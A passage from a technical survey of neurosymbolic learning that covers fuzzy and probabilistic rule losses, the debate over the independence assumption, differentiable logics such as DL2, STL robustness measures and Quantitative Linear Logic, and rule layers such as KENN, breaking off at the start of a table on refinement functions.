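Xu and colleagues reduce the computation by first compiling the rule into a circuit of "and" and "or" gates with two properties. The inputs of an "and" gate never share an atom, and the inputs of an "or" gate can never be true together. Multiplying at every "and" and adding at every "or" then gives the exact probability. An ordinary formula usually lacks these properties, which is why product operators give wrong probabilities for it. The computation takes time proportional to the size of the circuit, but for some rules the circuit is exponentially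 large.

Computing exact probabilities also doesn't guarantee better learning. In the tests of rules about time, it brought no clear gain in accuracy over direct fuzzy evaluation.

### The dispute over independence

Multiplying the atoms' probabilities assumes that the atoms are independent given the input. *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning* shows why this is a problem, using the example of a traffic light whose red and green lights are never on together. If the network gives red and green probabilities r and g, the rule that they are never both on has probability 1 − r · g, which is 1 only if r or g is 0.

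Now suppose that a blurry picture shows that one light is on, but not which one. The right answer is a 50% chance of red alone and a 50% chance of green alone. A network with one output per light can't express this, because outputs of 0.5 and 0.5 also imply a 25% chance that both are on. To minimize the loss, it has to give one of the lights a probability of 0, without any evidence that this light is off. The paper proves that, in general, the loss reaches its minimum only when the network is certain about enough atoms to guarantee that the rule holds. Fuzzy operators have the same problem because they also receive only one number per atom.

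In *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*, Faronius and Dos Martires (2025) reply that the critics trained only on examples that satisfy the rule, while the original loss can also use examples that break it. They tested this with pairs of handwritten digits, where 1 meant a light was on and 0 meant it was off. The only label was whether the pair obeyed the rule. Two independent networks learned to recognize the digits almost perfectly when trained on both kinds of pairs, but when trained only on pairs that obeyed the rule, they classified both lights as off for every input.

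Van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025) reply in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* that this test was too easy. A pair breaks the traffic-light rule only if both digits are 1, so labelling a pair as a violation also labels both of its digits. They instead labelled pairs by whether the two digits differ, which stays correct if the network swaps 0 and 1. In all 20 runs with independent outputs, the network learned to predict this label, but in 11 it had swapped the digits, and it was just as confident as in the other nine.

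A network that has no way to tell the two readings apart should give each a probability of 0.5. A network with independent outputs can't do this and still predict the label, but one with an output for each combination of digits can. With a suitable loss, the latter's average gap between confidence and accuracy was 7 percentage points, compared with 55 for independent outputs. But on the traffic-light task, the same network recognized only 76% of the digits, compared with 99.9% for independent outputs.

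Both sides seem to be right about the cases they tested. The original criticism matters most for the rule losses in this report, because a rule such as "all ravens are black" is supposed to hold for every unlabelled picture, so no examples break it. Faronius and Dos Martires point out that in such cases the rule is only added to an ordinary loss on labelled data. The labels then have to counteract the bias, which is harder when there are few labels.

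### Rules without derivatives

Fuzzy logic makes rules differentiable, but *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) lists the belief that the symbolic part must be differentiable among the field's common misconceptions. Training needs a gradient for the network's parameters, and computing it doesn't require differentiating through the program that does the reasoning.

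In Semantic Loss, the probability of a rule is a sum of products of the network's outputs, so it is differentiable however a program finds the satisfying assignments. DPNL, a method from 2026, finds them with a search procedure similar to those in SAT solvers.

EM-NeSy, also from 2026, uses the reasoning program to produce training targets. Suppose the network outputs 0.6 for A and 0.5 for B, and exactly one of them is true. The probability of "A without B" is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, and that of "B without A" is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. Since one of these cases must hold, dividing each by their sum gives targets of 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 for A and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for B. A already matches its target, so training only lowers B. With exact reasoning, this method gives the same gradient as Semantic Loss, and in this example it resolves the earlier conflict between the two product wordings about A.

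Other methods don't compute probabilities. Abductive learning revises the network's predictions until they are consistent with the rules, then uses the revised predictions as labels. I-MLE runs an ordinary solver several times on slightly altered inputs and estimates a gradient from the differences between its solutions. All these methods still need compute for the reasoning, and approximate reasoning changes the learning signal. The best remaining argument for fuzzy operators is that they need little compute.

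### Three properties that cannot coexist

Researchers have also designed new connectives specifically for training. They would like "and" to have three properties:

- Idempotence: f(a, a) = a, so writing a rule twice changes nothing.
- Associativity, as for t-norms: the grouping of rules doesn't matter.
- Strict responsiveness, or shadow-lifting: f increases whenever either input increases.

No function has all three. Varnai and Dimarogonas (2020), in *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks*, made this point in a short remark with an example, and *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, by Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues, calls it a no-go theorem. The proof takes only a few lines. By associativity and then idempotence,

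f(a, f(a, b)) = f(f(a, a), b) = f(a, b)

So f(a, ·) gives the same result for the inputs f(a, b) and b. A strictly increasing function never gives the same result for two different inputs, so f(a, b) = b. The same argument starting with f(f(a, b), b) shows that f(a, b) = a. Both can be true only if a = b, but the properties should hold for all inputs.

The theorem explains the trade-offs among the operators in earlier sections. The minimum is idempotent and associative, but it ignores the larger input. The product is associative and, for inputs above 0, responsive, but its value changes when a rule is repeated. An average is idempotent and responsive, but its result depends on how the inputs are grouped. With inputs 0, 0 and 1, averaging the last two first gives 0.25, while averaging the first two first gives 0.5. Logarithmic Logic Tensor Networks also kept idempotence and gave up associativity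 by dividing by n inside LogMeanExp.

### DL2, signal temporal logic and Quantitative Linear Logic

*Logic of Differentiable Logics* (2023) expresses fuzzy logics and two of these newer designs in one language, so people can write a rule once and change how a computer evaluates it. All three designs below allow truth values outside the range from 0 to 1.

DL2, which Marc Fischer and colleagues introduced in 2019, measures how badly the network breaks a rule. The value 0 means true, and larger numbers mean worse violations. Its basic statements are comparisons, as *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (2026) sets out:

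- x ≤ y has the value max(x − y, 0).
- "A and B" has the value a + b.
- "A or B" has the value a · b.

DL2 has no operation for "not", so it moves negations inward until they reverse a comparison. The sum, used for "and", is associative and strictly responsive, but it isn't idempotent, since writing a rule twice doubles its penalty. The product makes sense as "or" because it is 0 when either side is true. But when violations are large, "or" can have a higher penalty than "and", although it should be easier to satisfy. If A has a penalty of 3 and B has a penalty of 4, "A and B" has a penalty of 7 and "A or B" has a penalty of 12.

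Signal temporal logic (STL) is a language for requirements on quantities that change over time, such as "the robot reaches the charging station within four seconds". A robustness measure gives each requirement a number that is positive if the robot meets it with room to spare and negative if the robot fails. The traditional measure uses the minimum for "and". Varnai and Dimarogonas replaced this with a smoother function. If m is the smallest of the inputs ρᵢ, and dᵢ = (ρᵢ − m)/m, then "and" is

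- Σ m · e^(dᵢ) · e^(ν·dᵢ) / Σ e^(ν·dᵢ) if m is negative,
- Σ ρᵢ · e^(−ν·dᵢ) / Σ e^(−ν·dᵢ) if m is positive,
- 0 if m is 0.

Both formulas are weighted averages in which the smallest input has the largest weight. As ν grows, they approach the minimum. "Not" changes the sign, and "or" follows from "and" and "not" by De Morgan's law.

This measure is idempotent but not associative. It also isn't strictly responsive everywhere, because Varnai and Dimarogonas require responsiveness only where all the inputs are equal. When ν = 3, the value in their experiments, and one requirement is fixed at −1, the conjunction improves from −1 to −0.92 as the other requirement rises from −1 to −0.6, then falls back to almost −1 as that requirement rises further to 1. Varnai and Dimarogonas prove that some decrease of this kind is unavoidable given the other properties they want.

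They tested the measure on a simulated robot that had to learn, by trial and error, to keep visiting two regions. In successful runs, the robot met the requirements 20–25% faster than with the minimum. But when it got no hints about timing, only 60% of runs produced a workable solution, compared with 84% for the minimum.

Quantitative Linear Logic (QLL), from May 2026, uses numbers from −∞ (true) to +∞ (false), so its values behave like losses. A rule counts as satisfied at 0 or below. The logic has two kinds of "and", an idea it takes from linear logic, which treats statements as resources that can't be copied freely. One kind is ordinary addition. The other, which the experiments used, is a smooth version of the maximum:

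- "A and B" is (1/p) · ln(e^(pa) + e^(pb)).
- "A or B" is −(1/p) · ln(e^(−pa) + e^(−pb)).
- "Not A" is −a.
- "If A then B" is b − a.

The derivatives of this "and" are always positive and add up to 1. With p = 1, a = 1 and b = −1, they are 0.88 and 0.12, so the false statement gets most of the signal and the other gets the rest. As p grows, "and" approaches the maximum and "or" the minimum.

QLL keeps associativity and responsiveness but gives up idempotence. If A has value a, "A and A" has value a + (ln 2)/p, and the added constant can change whether a rule counts as satisfied. With p = 1, the "or" of two slightly false statements, each with value 0.1, is about −0.59, which counts as true. With p = 10, it is 0.03, which correctly counts as false.

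### Testing by formal verification

Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues compared QLL with the other logics on rules that must hold for a picture and for every slightly altered version of it. During training, projected gradient descent searches for the small change to each picture that most violates the rule, and the network learns from the altered picture. The logic supplies the gradient for both steps.

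After training, they searched again for changes that make each network break the rule, though failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists. They also ran formal verification with Marabou, a program that tries to prove that the rule holds for all allowed changes to a given picture. Marabou had 30 seconds for each picture, so some cases remained undecided. They used very small networks to make verification possible, and ran each setting five times with different random starts.

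The hardest rule for MNIST digits required the correct class to keep the highest score when each pixel changes by up to 0.2. The table gives percentages of test images, with the standard deviation over the five runs.

| Logic | No violation found by a search with the same logic | No violation found by a search with QLL | Verified | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 94.3 ± 3.0 | 0.3 ± 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 ± 0.6 |
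| DL2 | 70.4 ± 34.0 | 23.1 ± 20.3 | 10.4 ± 21.6 | 26.4 ± 32.8 |
| STL measure | 68.5 ± 34.9 | 8.2 ± 3.4 | 0 | 4.0 ± 6.2 |
| QLL | 67.7 ± 4.0 | 67.8 ± 4.0 | 46.0 ± 23.2 | 30.0 ± 28.8 |

The other three fuzzy logics had almost the same results as the product. The QLL search broke nearly all the fuzzy networks, although they look the most robust when judged by searches with their own logic. Their fuzzy implications are flat wherever the rule holds, so a search that starts from a picture satisfying the rule has no slope to follow. Training used the same kind of search, so it probably had few useful violations to learn from.

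The spreads in the "verified" column are very wide. DL2's mean of 10.4 and standard deviation of 21.6 over five runs are possible only if one run reached at least 46% and the other four verified almost nothing. DL2's best run was therefore about as good as QLL's average. The difference between the two means is about 2.5 times its standard error, which is decent evidence that QLL is more reliable but a poor basis for estimating by how much. QLL was slightly less accurate on unaltered digits, at 96.1%, compared with 97.1% for DL2 and 97.6% for ordinary training.

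The evidence is stronger for a rule about Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothes and shoes. For a picture of a garment, the correct class must score higher than every type of footwear, and vice versa. With QLL at p = 1, the rule was verified for 97.4% of pictures, compared with 31.0 ± 19.0% for DL2 and at most 28.4% for the STL measure. Another 36.6% were undecided for DL2, but it would still be far behind if they all satisfied the rule. QLL's 97.4% is the best result from four values of p, and the others gave 87–90%. The test didn't include any fuzzy logics.

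Two other rules help explain QLL's advantage. One required only that the correct class score above a fixed threshold, so it contained no "and" or "or". On MNIST, QLL and the STL measure had identical results for this rule, with 93.4% verified, while DL2 had 24.2%. The only relevant difference is that DL2's penalty stops at 0 once the rule holds, while the other two go negative and so keep providing a gradient. That difference can't explain why the STL measure failed on the harder digit rule, so the connectives seem to matter as well.

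On photographs of dice, with the rule that opposite faces can't both be visible, QLL and the STL measure each had about 82% verified at their best settings. The fuzzy logics stayed at about 12%, the same as training without rules. When the rule was that exactly one face of each opposite pair must be visible, QLL had 14.7 ± 10.3% verified, the STL measure 10.6 ± 9.1% and ordinary training 6.2 ± 6.2%. These results are too close to rank the three methods. Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues describe their experiments as purely demonstrative, and they have no proof that a low QLL loss means a network will pass verification.

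In an earlier comparison by Flinkow and colleagues, by contrast, fuzzy logics did better than DL2 on rules with an implication, while DL2 was slightly ahead on a rule about groups of classes. That study tuned the weight of the rule loss for each logic, whereas the 2026 study set it automatically so that the gradient from the rules was always half as large as the gradient from the labels. The automatic setting is fairer in that no logic gets more tuning than another, but it doesn't show how well each logic would do with its own best weight.

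## Adding rules as a layer of the network

A rule layer, unlike a rule loss, remains part of the network after training. In Knowledge Enhanced Neural Networks (KENN), a 2019 system by Daniele and Serafini, this layer adds a correction for each clause to the outputs of an ordinary classifier. Backpropagation through these corrections trains the classifier and the rule weights together.

### The smallest change that makes a clause truer

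KENN uses Gödel's "or", which takes the maximum, so the Anna and Bob clause, with literals at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, has a truth value of 0.3. To raise it to 0.4, some literal has to reach 0.4. That takes a change of 0.1 for the highest literal, 0.2 for the middle one and 0.3 for the lowest. Raising a second literal to 0.4 as well would not change the clause's truth value.

The same argument applies to any clause. The maximum rises by d only if some literal ends up d above the old maximum, and only the highest literal can reach that value with a change of d.

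Daniele and Serafini use the name "t-conorm boost function" for a function that takes the truth values of a clause's literals and returns an amount to add to each. The amounts are never negative and never push a truth value above 1. Since no literal falls, the "or" can't fall either. Mascari (2023), in *Beyond Material Implication*, a master's thesis from the same research group, sets out the proof that raising only the highest literal is minimal for Gödel's "or": any boost function that makes a smaller change leaves the clause less true. (With Łukasiewicz's "or", which adds the truth values, it would make no difference which literal rises.)

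The classifier's outputs therefore determine which part of the rule the layer adjusts. The clause about Anna and Bob can be made true in three ways, and the layer applies the correction to the one that the classifier already rates closest to true. If the classifier favors the wrong one, the layer makes the mistake worse.

### Logits and softmax

KENN adds its corrections to the logits, before the sigmoid, because adding fixed amounts to truth values would soon produce numbers above 1. The sigmoid keeps the results between 0 and 1, and because it is increasing, the literal with the highest logit also has the highest truth value. As in the Gödel Trick, negating an atom changes the sign of its logit.

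Working with logits also makes confident predictions harder to change. Adding 1 to the logit raises a truth value of 0.5 to 0.73, but raises 0.95 only to 0.98.

Picking the single highest literal would make the correction jump between atoms whenever two literals are almost equal. KENN replaces this hard choice with the softmax function, which turns any list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. If vᵢ is the logit of literal i, then

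shareᵢ = e^(vᵢ) / (e^(v₁) + e^(v₂) + … + e^(vₖ))

Two literals with equal logits each get half of the correction. If their logits differ by 3, the higher one gets 95%. The correction is no longer quite the smallest possible, since every literal now moves at least a little, but it changes smoothly with the logits.

### One clause, step by step

For an atom A with logit z, the corrected output is

y′ = σ(z + sum over clauses containing A of (± w · share))

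Here w is the clause's rule weight, and the share is the one for A's literal. The sign is plus if A appears without negation and minus if it appears negated, because making "not A" truer means lowering A.

Suppose the classifier gives Smokes(Anna) a logit of 2, Friends(Anna, Bob) a logit of 3 and Smokes(Bob) a logit of 0, and the rule weight is 1.5. The literals of the clause are ¬Smokes(Anna), ¬Friends(Anna, Bob) and Smokes(Bob), so their logits are −2, −3 and 0. The exponentials are 0.135, 0.050 and 1, which sum to 1.185. Dividing each exponential by this sum gives the share for its literal.

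| Atom | Share | Change in logit | Truth value before | Truth value after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smokes(Anna) | 0.114 | −0.17 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Friends(Anna, Bob) | 0.042 | −0.06 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Smokes(Bob) | 0.844 | +1.27 | 0.50 | 0.78 |

The layer has in effect used modus ponens to infer that Bob probably smokes, since Anna smokes and they are friends. With other inputs, the same formula gives modus tollens. If Smokes(Anna) has a logit of 0.5 and Smokes(Bob) a logit of −3, most of the correction goes to Smokes(Anna), whose truth value falls from 0.62 to 0.31, while that of Smokes(Bob) stays at about 0.05.

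The rule also has little effect when two people aren't friends. If the logit of Friends(Anna, Bob) in the original example is −3 instead of 3, the literal ¬Friends(Anna, Bob) receives 95% of the correction, so Smokes(Bob) rises only from 0.50 to 0.52.

The shares always add up to 1, so every clause gets a total correction of w, even if it is already satisfied. This often does little harm, because most of the correction then goes to a literal that is already nearly true, where the sigmoid is flat. But if all three logits are 0, the layer lowers Smokes(Anna) and Friends(Anna, Bob) to 0.38 and raises Smokes(Bob) to 0.62, based only on the rule.

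Conversely, a correction of fixed size may be too small to fix a clear violation. If Smokes(Bob) has a logit of −3 and the other two logits are 2 and 3, the clause's truth value rises from 0.12 to 0.24, which still rounds to false.

### Pairs of objects

The first version of KENN handled only properties of single objects. For these, a table with one row per object and one column per predicate is enough, and the computer can process every row separately. The smoker rule needs two people and the relation between them, so its atoms don't fit in one row. Daniele and Serafini (2022), in *Knowledge Enhanced Neural Networks for relational domains*, extended the architecture to such rules:

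1. One table holds the logits for single objects, such as Smokes(Bob). Another has a row for each pair of interest and holds the logits for relations, such as Friends(Anna, Bob).
2. A join, as in a database, builds a third table. Its row for Anna and Bob contains the logits of Smokes(Anna), Smokes(Bob) and Friends(Anna, Bob).
3. The layer computes the corrections for each row of the joined table, as in the example above.
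4. For each atom, it adds up the corrections from all the rows that contain it, and then adds the total to the atom's logit.

The last step is necessary because Smokes(Bob) appears in the row of every pair that includes Bob. If three of Bob's friends smoke, and each has the same logits as Anna, their groundings together add 3.8 to the logit of Smokes(Bob) and raise its truth value from 0.50 to 0.98. Adding the corrections treats each friend as separate evidence, which overstates the evidence if the friends influence one another.

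The rule works like a vote among Bob's friends, so friends who don't smoke lower his logit for smoking. If Carol has a logit of −2 for smoking and Friends(Bob, Carol) has a logit of 3, then under the rule Bob's smoking would make Carol a smoker, so the layer lowers Bob's logit by 1.27, which exactly cancels the correction from Anna.

The number of rows can grow with the square of the number of objects, but most pairs can be left out. Daniele and Serafini tested the extension on Citeseer, a collection of 3,312 scientific papers with 4,732 citations, using the rule that a paper has the same topic as the papers it cites. Including every pair would give almost 11 million rows. But for a pair with no citation, the literal "x does not cite y" is certainly true and receives nearly all of the correction, so dropping the row changes almost nothing.

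KENN with three rule layers took 8.0 seconds per run on average, compared with 2.5 seconds for the network alone. Semantic-Based Regularization took 87 seconds. Relational Neural Machines, which also learn rule weights, took 216 seconds because they search for the most probable combination of all the atoms after every training step and again at prediction time. KENN is fast because it computes the correction for each clause separately.

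### What a layer can represent and a loss can't

A rule layer adds to the functions that a network can represent, whereas a rule loss only changes which of the functions it could already represent the network learns.

Logistic regression applies a sigmoid to a weighted sum of its inputs. Suppose it has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and the output Y should be true if exactly one of them is 1 (the "exclusive or", or XOR). No choice of weights can do this. If the four cases are the corners of a square, the two that should be true are diagonally opposite, so the straight line that logistic regression draws between true and false can classify at most three of the four correctly. A rule loss can't help, because its gradient only moves the line.

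Now add a rule layer. Let A be true when the first input is 1 and B when the second is 1. Four clauses define XOR:

- ¬A ∨ ¬B ∨ ¬Y
- A ∨ B ∨ ¬Y
- ¬A ∨ B ∨ Y
- A ∨ ¬B ∨ Y

A logistic regression can easily give A a logit of 4 when the first input is 1 and −4 when it is 0, and do the same for B with the second input. Suppose the logit of Y always starts at 0. If A is true and B is false, the literals in the third clause have logits of −4, −4 and 0, so Y gets 96% of that clause's correction. In each of the other three clauses, a literal of A or B is already true, and Y gets less than 2%. With a rule weight of 4, the logit of Y rises to 3.75 and its truth value to 0.98. In the same way, the first clause lowers the truth value of Y to 0.02 when both inputs are 1, and the second clause does when both are 0.

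The clauses in this example already contain the answer, so the network doesn't discover it. A network with a hidden layer can also represent XOR without rules. The extra functions should help most when the underlying network is too simple to express the rule or has too few examples to learn it.

Daniele and Serafini also report that KENN beat Logic Tensor Networks at recognizing relationships between objects in photographs when both used the same rules. This result fits the argument, but KENN also has the advantage of using the rules at prediction time, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the extra functions.

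### When rules collide

Adding up the corrections works well if the clauses share no atoms. Consider two clauses that do:

- ¬A ∨ B ("if A, then B")
- ¬B ∨ C ("if B, then C")

With the hard choice, the first clause raises B if B is its higher literal, and the second lowers B if ¬B is its higher literal. When both happen, the two corrections work against each other. This isn't rare for random predictions. Suppose the truth values of A, B and C are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and B has the value b. Then B is higher than ¬A with probability b, and ¬B is higher than C with probability 1 − b. Both happen with probability b(1 − b), which averages to 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6 over all values of b.

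With three literals in each clause, the same calculation gives 1/30, so longer clauses collide less often. On the other hand, an atom in relational data may appear in dozens of groundings. Bob's smoking and non-smoking friends are an example of one rule colliding with itself. (There the cancellation is sensible, since the evidence really is mixed.)

Daniele and Serafini's remedy is to stack several rule layers, so that each works on the corrected logits from the one before. Suppose A has a logit of 2, B has 0.2 and C has −1, and the rule weights are 1 for the first clause and 0.5 for the second. With the hard choice, the logits change like this:

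| After layer | B | C |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | −1 |
| 1 | 0.7 | −1 |
| 2 | 1.2 | −1 |
| 3 | 2.2 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 0 |
| 5 | 4.2 | 0.5 |

In the first two layers, both clauses act on B, which moves in the direction set by the clause with the larger weight. Once the truth value of ¬B falls below that of C, the second clause starts to raise C, and after five layers all three atoms are true. A single layer would have left "if B, then C" less true than before.

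The argument that enough layers will satisfy both clauses allows the two weights to be equal, but with equal weights it fails for the hard choice. The corrections to B cancel exactly, so every later layer starts from the same logits. The softmax avoids this particular failure because C gets a share of the correction from the first layer.

Stacking layers also lets a correction spread from one person to the next, so one layer can change Bob's truth value because of Anna's, and the next can change Carol's because of Bob's. On the citation data, accuracy usually improved with more layers, levelling off at about three. But no number of layers guarantees that the final predictions satisfy the rules. A refinement function, by contrast, calculates the change needed to give the formula a chosen truth value.

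### Rules that change only the consequent

Li and Srikumar (2019), in *Augmenting Neural Networks with First-order Logic*, use a similar correction but apply it only to the "then" part of a rule. If a neuron normally computes g(Wx), where x is its input, W its weights and g its activation function, the augmented neuron computes

y = g(Wx + ρ · d(z))

Here d(z) measures how true the antecedent is, and ρ is the rule weight, set by hand. For an antecedent of n statements joined by "and", d(z) is Łukasiewicz's "and", max(0, z₁ + … + zₙ − n + 1). If the consequent is negated, the rule subtracts the correction instead of adding it.

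For Anna and Bob, d is 0.88 + 0.95 − 1 = 0.83. With ρ = 1.5, this raises the logit of Smokes(Bob) by 1.25 and its truth value to 0.78, which matches KENN's result to two decimal places. The methods differ when Bob almost certainly doesn't smoke. In the earlier example, with Anna at 0.62 and Bob at 0.05, KENN lowers Anna's value to 0.31, while Li and Srikumar's neuron leaves Anna's value unchanged and raises Bob's to 0.11.

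A rule added as a layer must have a single literal as its consequent, or several joined by "and", in which case it is split into separate rules. The network must also compute the antecedent before the consequent. The smoker rule breaks this requirement because Bob's value depends on Anna's in one grounding and Anna's depends on Bob's in another. One solution is to use the uncorrected values in the antecedent and treat the corrected ones as separate neurons. Within these limits, a rule can act on any neuron with a known meaning, including those deep inside the network.

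Li and Srikumar used this freedom in a reading comprehension task, where a network finds the answer to a question in a paragraph. Some of its neurons, the attention weights, match words in the question with words in the text. The rule was to match two words if ConceptNet, a database of common-sense relations, lists them as related. With 10% of the training data, the rule raised the F1 score from 57.5 to 61.5, and with all of it from 75.7 to 77.4. When the network also used ELMo, an early pretrained language model, the gain with 10% of the data was only 1.2 points. They note that this rule amounts to giving the network word relatedness as an extra input, so the gains are better evidence for the usefulness of ConceptNet than of logic.

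A second test used a rule known to be unreliable. The task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and the rule was, roughly, that it doesn't if content words in the two sentences have no match. The table gives accuracy averaged over three runs.

| Training data | No rules | Match related words | Unreliable rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 61.2% | 64.9% | 62.5% |
| 10% | 78.9% | 80.1% | 79.3% |
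| 100% | 87.1% | 86.9% | 87.0% |

Even the unreliable rule helped when examples were scarce. With the full half-million examples, neither rule helped, although Li and Srikumar had halved the rule weights by then. They had to choose a weight for each rule and each amount of data, whereas KENN learns its rule weights during training.

In their third test, dividing sentences into phrases, Li and Srikumar applied the rules to the final outputs. Five rules, such as "a noun is not part of a verb phrase", raised accuracy from 87.2% to 88.9% with 5% of the data and from 94.1% to 94.8% with all of it. A conditional random field, which learns how neighbouring labels fit together and predicts them jointly, lowered accuracy to 86.6% with 5% of the data. When several rules act on one neuron, they add the rules' corrections together, so the corrections can collide, as they can in KENN.

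Mascari brought the one-way correction into KENN by replacing the clause with Gödel's implication. If the antecedent has a truth value of a and the consequent c, there are two cases:

- If a is at most c, the rule is already completely true, and the layer changes nothing.
- If a is above c, the layer raises the consequent by at most a − c and leaves the antecedent alone.

When the correction is large enough to close the gap between a and c, lowering a requires the same total absolute change as raising c. Mascari chose to raise c because a smaller correction has to do so anyway, since the truth value of Gödel's implication is c whenever a is above c. If the consequent contains several literals joined by "or", the old boost function picks the literal with the highest truth value. An ordinary clause is then the special case where the antecedent is always true.

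This version removes the corrections to satisfied rules, and it suits tasks in which rules derive new statements from old ones. In one of Mascari's tests, the network had to add two handwritten digits using rules such as "if the first digit is 3 and the second is 5, the sum is 8". In another, it had to classify Sudoku grids made of images as valid or invalid. The one-way version did about as well as other neurosymbolic methods on these tasks, while the original KENN could not reproduce the results. For correcting existing predictions, such as paper topics or relationships in photographs, the one-way version was understandably not always better, because the error in those tasks may well be in the antecedent.

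### Graph networks and joint inference

KENN originally sat on top of networks that processed each object separately, so the rules were their only source of information about links. In *Knowledge Enhanced Graph Neural Networks*, Werner, Layaïda and colleagues (2023) put the same layers on top of graph neural networks, where each layer already updates an object's vector using the vectors of the objects linked to it.

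Werner and colleagues used one rule per class, stating that linked objects belong to the same class. They tested the rules on three citation datasets and one image dataset. The rules clearly improved a plain network on the citation data. They brought no significant gain to graph networks on any of the four datasets, and on Citeseer most of the learned rule weights were close to zero. Werner and colleagues suggest that a graph network can learn such a simple rule by itself, which would make the rule layer redundant.

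Another of their settings supports the same conclusion. Links are known facts, so the developers choose their logit. A high value such as 10 makes a link almost certain. For both graph networks on Citeseer, however, the automatic search for good settings gave 0.5, which corresponds to a truth value of only 0.62. Much of the correction then goes to the literal "there is no link", where it has no effect. With logits of 2 and 0 for the two papers, lowering the link's logit from 10 to 0.5 reduces the share of the correction that reaches the second paper from 88% to 57%.

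These tests used about the simplest relational rules possible, so they don't show how well the layer would work with knowledge that is hard for a graph network to learn. The method also requires the links to be complete and known in advance. Each added layer lets more distant objects affect a prediction, so the number of objects held in memory can grow exponentially with the number of layers.

*LogicMP* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) takes more account of how rules interact than KENN does. A KENN layer computes all its corrections from the same starting values, so they can respond to one another only when layers are stacked. LogicMP's layer treats the rules as a Markov logic network and runs mean-field inference, which repeatedly updates the probability of each atom using the current probabilities of the others. It uses the repeated structure of the groundings to carry out each round as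 a set of parallel operations, which keeps the computation manageable. LogicMP was more accurate and faster than competing methods on tasks with images, graphs and text.

### Rules whose concepts have no labels

All the systems above need people to supply meaningful rules. In *Learning to Reason*, Srinivas, Niemeijer and Köster (2026) instead generate rules at random and let the network learn meanings for them. Their system, KLUE, recognizes which kinds of objects appear in a picture. Besides the ordinary outputs for classes such as "dog", the network has 100 outputs for concepts without names or labels. A rule might be "if concepts 5, 17 and 80 are present, there is a dog". Each such rule also yields negative rules stating that the same concepts rule out every other class.

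KLUE corrects the logit of each class, as KENN does:

new logit = old logit + α · (average truth of positive rules − average truth of negative rules)

The averages give more weight to truer rules, and α is 5 by default. The ordinary classification loss on the corrected outputs also trains the concept outputs. Extra loss terms keep the concepts different from each other and from the classes, and an optional term requires each class to imply its concepts.

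KLUE's correction depends on how true a rule is, whereas KENN's correction makes the rule truer. In the version of KLUE that uses Reichenbach's implication, a positive rule for "dog" can therefore add more to the logit of "dog" when the rule's concepts are absent than when they are present. For example, if "dog" has a truth value of 0.5, the rule has a truth value of 1 when the concepts are absent and 0.5 when they are present. Since the concepts have no labels, the network can adapt by learning them the other way round, but the rules then no longer mean what they appear to mean.

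The table shows the mean average precision, a score from 0 to 100, for two standard image collections and two underlying networks, Wide ResNet (an older convolutional design) and Swin (a newer transformer). Each score is an average over three runs. The KLUE column shows the best of four variants.

| Network and test images | Without KLUE | With KLUE |
|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, PASCAL VOC | 87.7 | 91.3 |
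| Wide ResNet, COCO | 72.0 | 80.8 |
| Swin, PASCAL VOC | 91.3 | 92.4 |
| Swin, COCO | 82.2 | 82.8 |

The gains are large for the older network and small for the newer one. When trained on PASCAL VOC and tested on COCO, the older network improved from 64.3 to 74.4, while the newer one stayed at about 72.5.

It is hard to attribute these gains to the logic. Changing the number of concepts from 10 to 160 made almost no difference to the score, and Srinivas and colleagues suspect that many of the concepts are redundant. They also did not test a network with the same number of extra outputs and a correction without rules, so the improvement could come from the additional parameters and loss terms.

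## Correcting predictions so that they satisfy the rules

Instead of fixing the size of each correction, as KENN does, a system can choose the result first and then calculate the correction. Given a network's truth values and a formula, the task is to find the closest truth values for which the formula reaches a chosen target. Daniele, van Krieken and colleagues (2022), in *Refining neural network predictions using background knowledge*, use the term refinement function for a function that reaches the target, and call it minimal if no smaller change would be enough. If t stands for the network's truth values, f for the formula and τ for the target, the problem is:

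minimize ‖t̂ − t‖ subject to f(t̂) = τ and 0 ≤ t̂ᵢ ≤ 1 for every atom i

The distance is usually the sum of the absolute changes. A target of 1 makes the formula a hard constraint. If a target is unreachable, the refinement function uses the highest possible value instead. For example, "A and not A" can never exceed 0.5 with Gödel operators.

### Why the general problem is hard

If the formula consists of clauses joined by "and" and the target is 1, Gödel and product operators require every clause to be completely true, so each clause must contain a literal whose value is exactly 1. Any answer therefore contains a solution to the ordinary true-or-false formula, and a program that always found an answer could solve every satisfiability problem. The task is thus NP-hard, and no polynomial-time algorithm for it is known. Daniele and colleagues equate the search for the closest answer with partial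 maximum satisfiability, in which some clauses are mandatory and the solver satisfies as many of the others as it can. Here the rules are mandatory and the network's predictions are optional.

Łukasiewicz operators avoid this difficulty because they make the requirements linear inequalities, so standard solvers can find the closest point quickly. But the answer may be logically useless, because setting every atom to 0.5 makes every clause with two or more different literals completely true.

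### Correcting a single "and" or "or"

For one connective, the minimal correction has an exact formula. These are the corrections that raise its truth value:

- Gödel's "or" needs only its highest input raised to the target, which is also the idea behind KENN's boost function. Gödel's "and" needs every input below the target raised to it.
- Łukasiewicz's operators add the same amount to every input. For "or", this is the gap between the target and the current sum, divided by the number of inputs. For "and", an input that reaches 1 stops there and the others make up the difference.
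- The product "or" needs only its highest input raised, to 1 − (1 − τ)/Π(1 − tⱼ), where the product runs over the other inputs.
- The product "and" needs its lowest inputs raised to a common level λ. If the K highest of n inputs stay where they are, λ = (τ / product of those K inputs)^(1/(n − K)). The right K is the one for which the inputs that stay are at least λ and the others are below it.

The table applies these formulas to the three literals of the Anna and Bob clause and to a simple "and".

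| Operators | "Or" of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, target 0.9 | Total change | "And" of 0.7 and 0.6, target 0.8 | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
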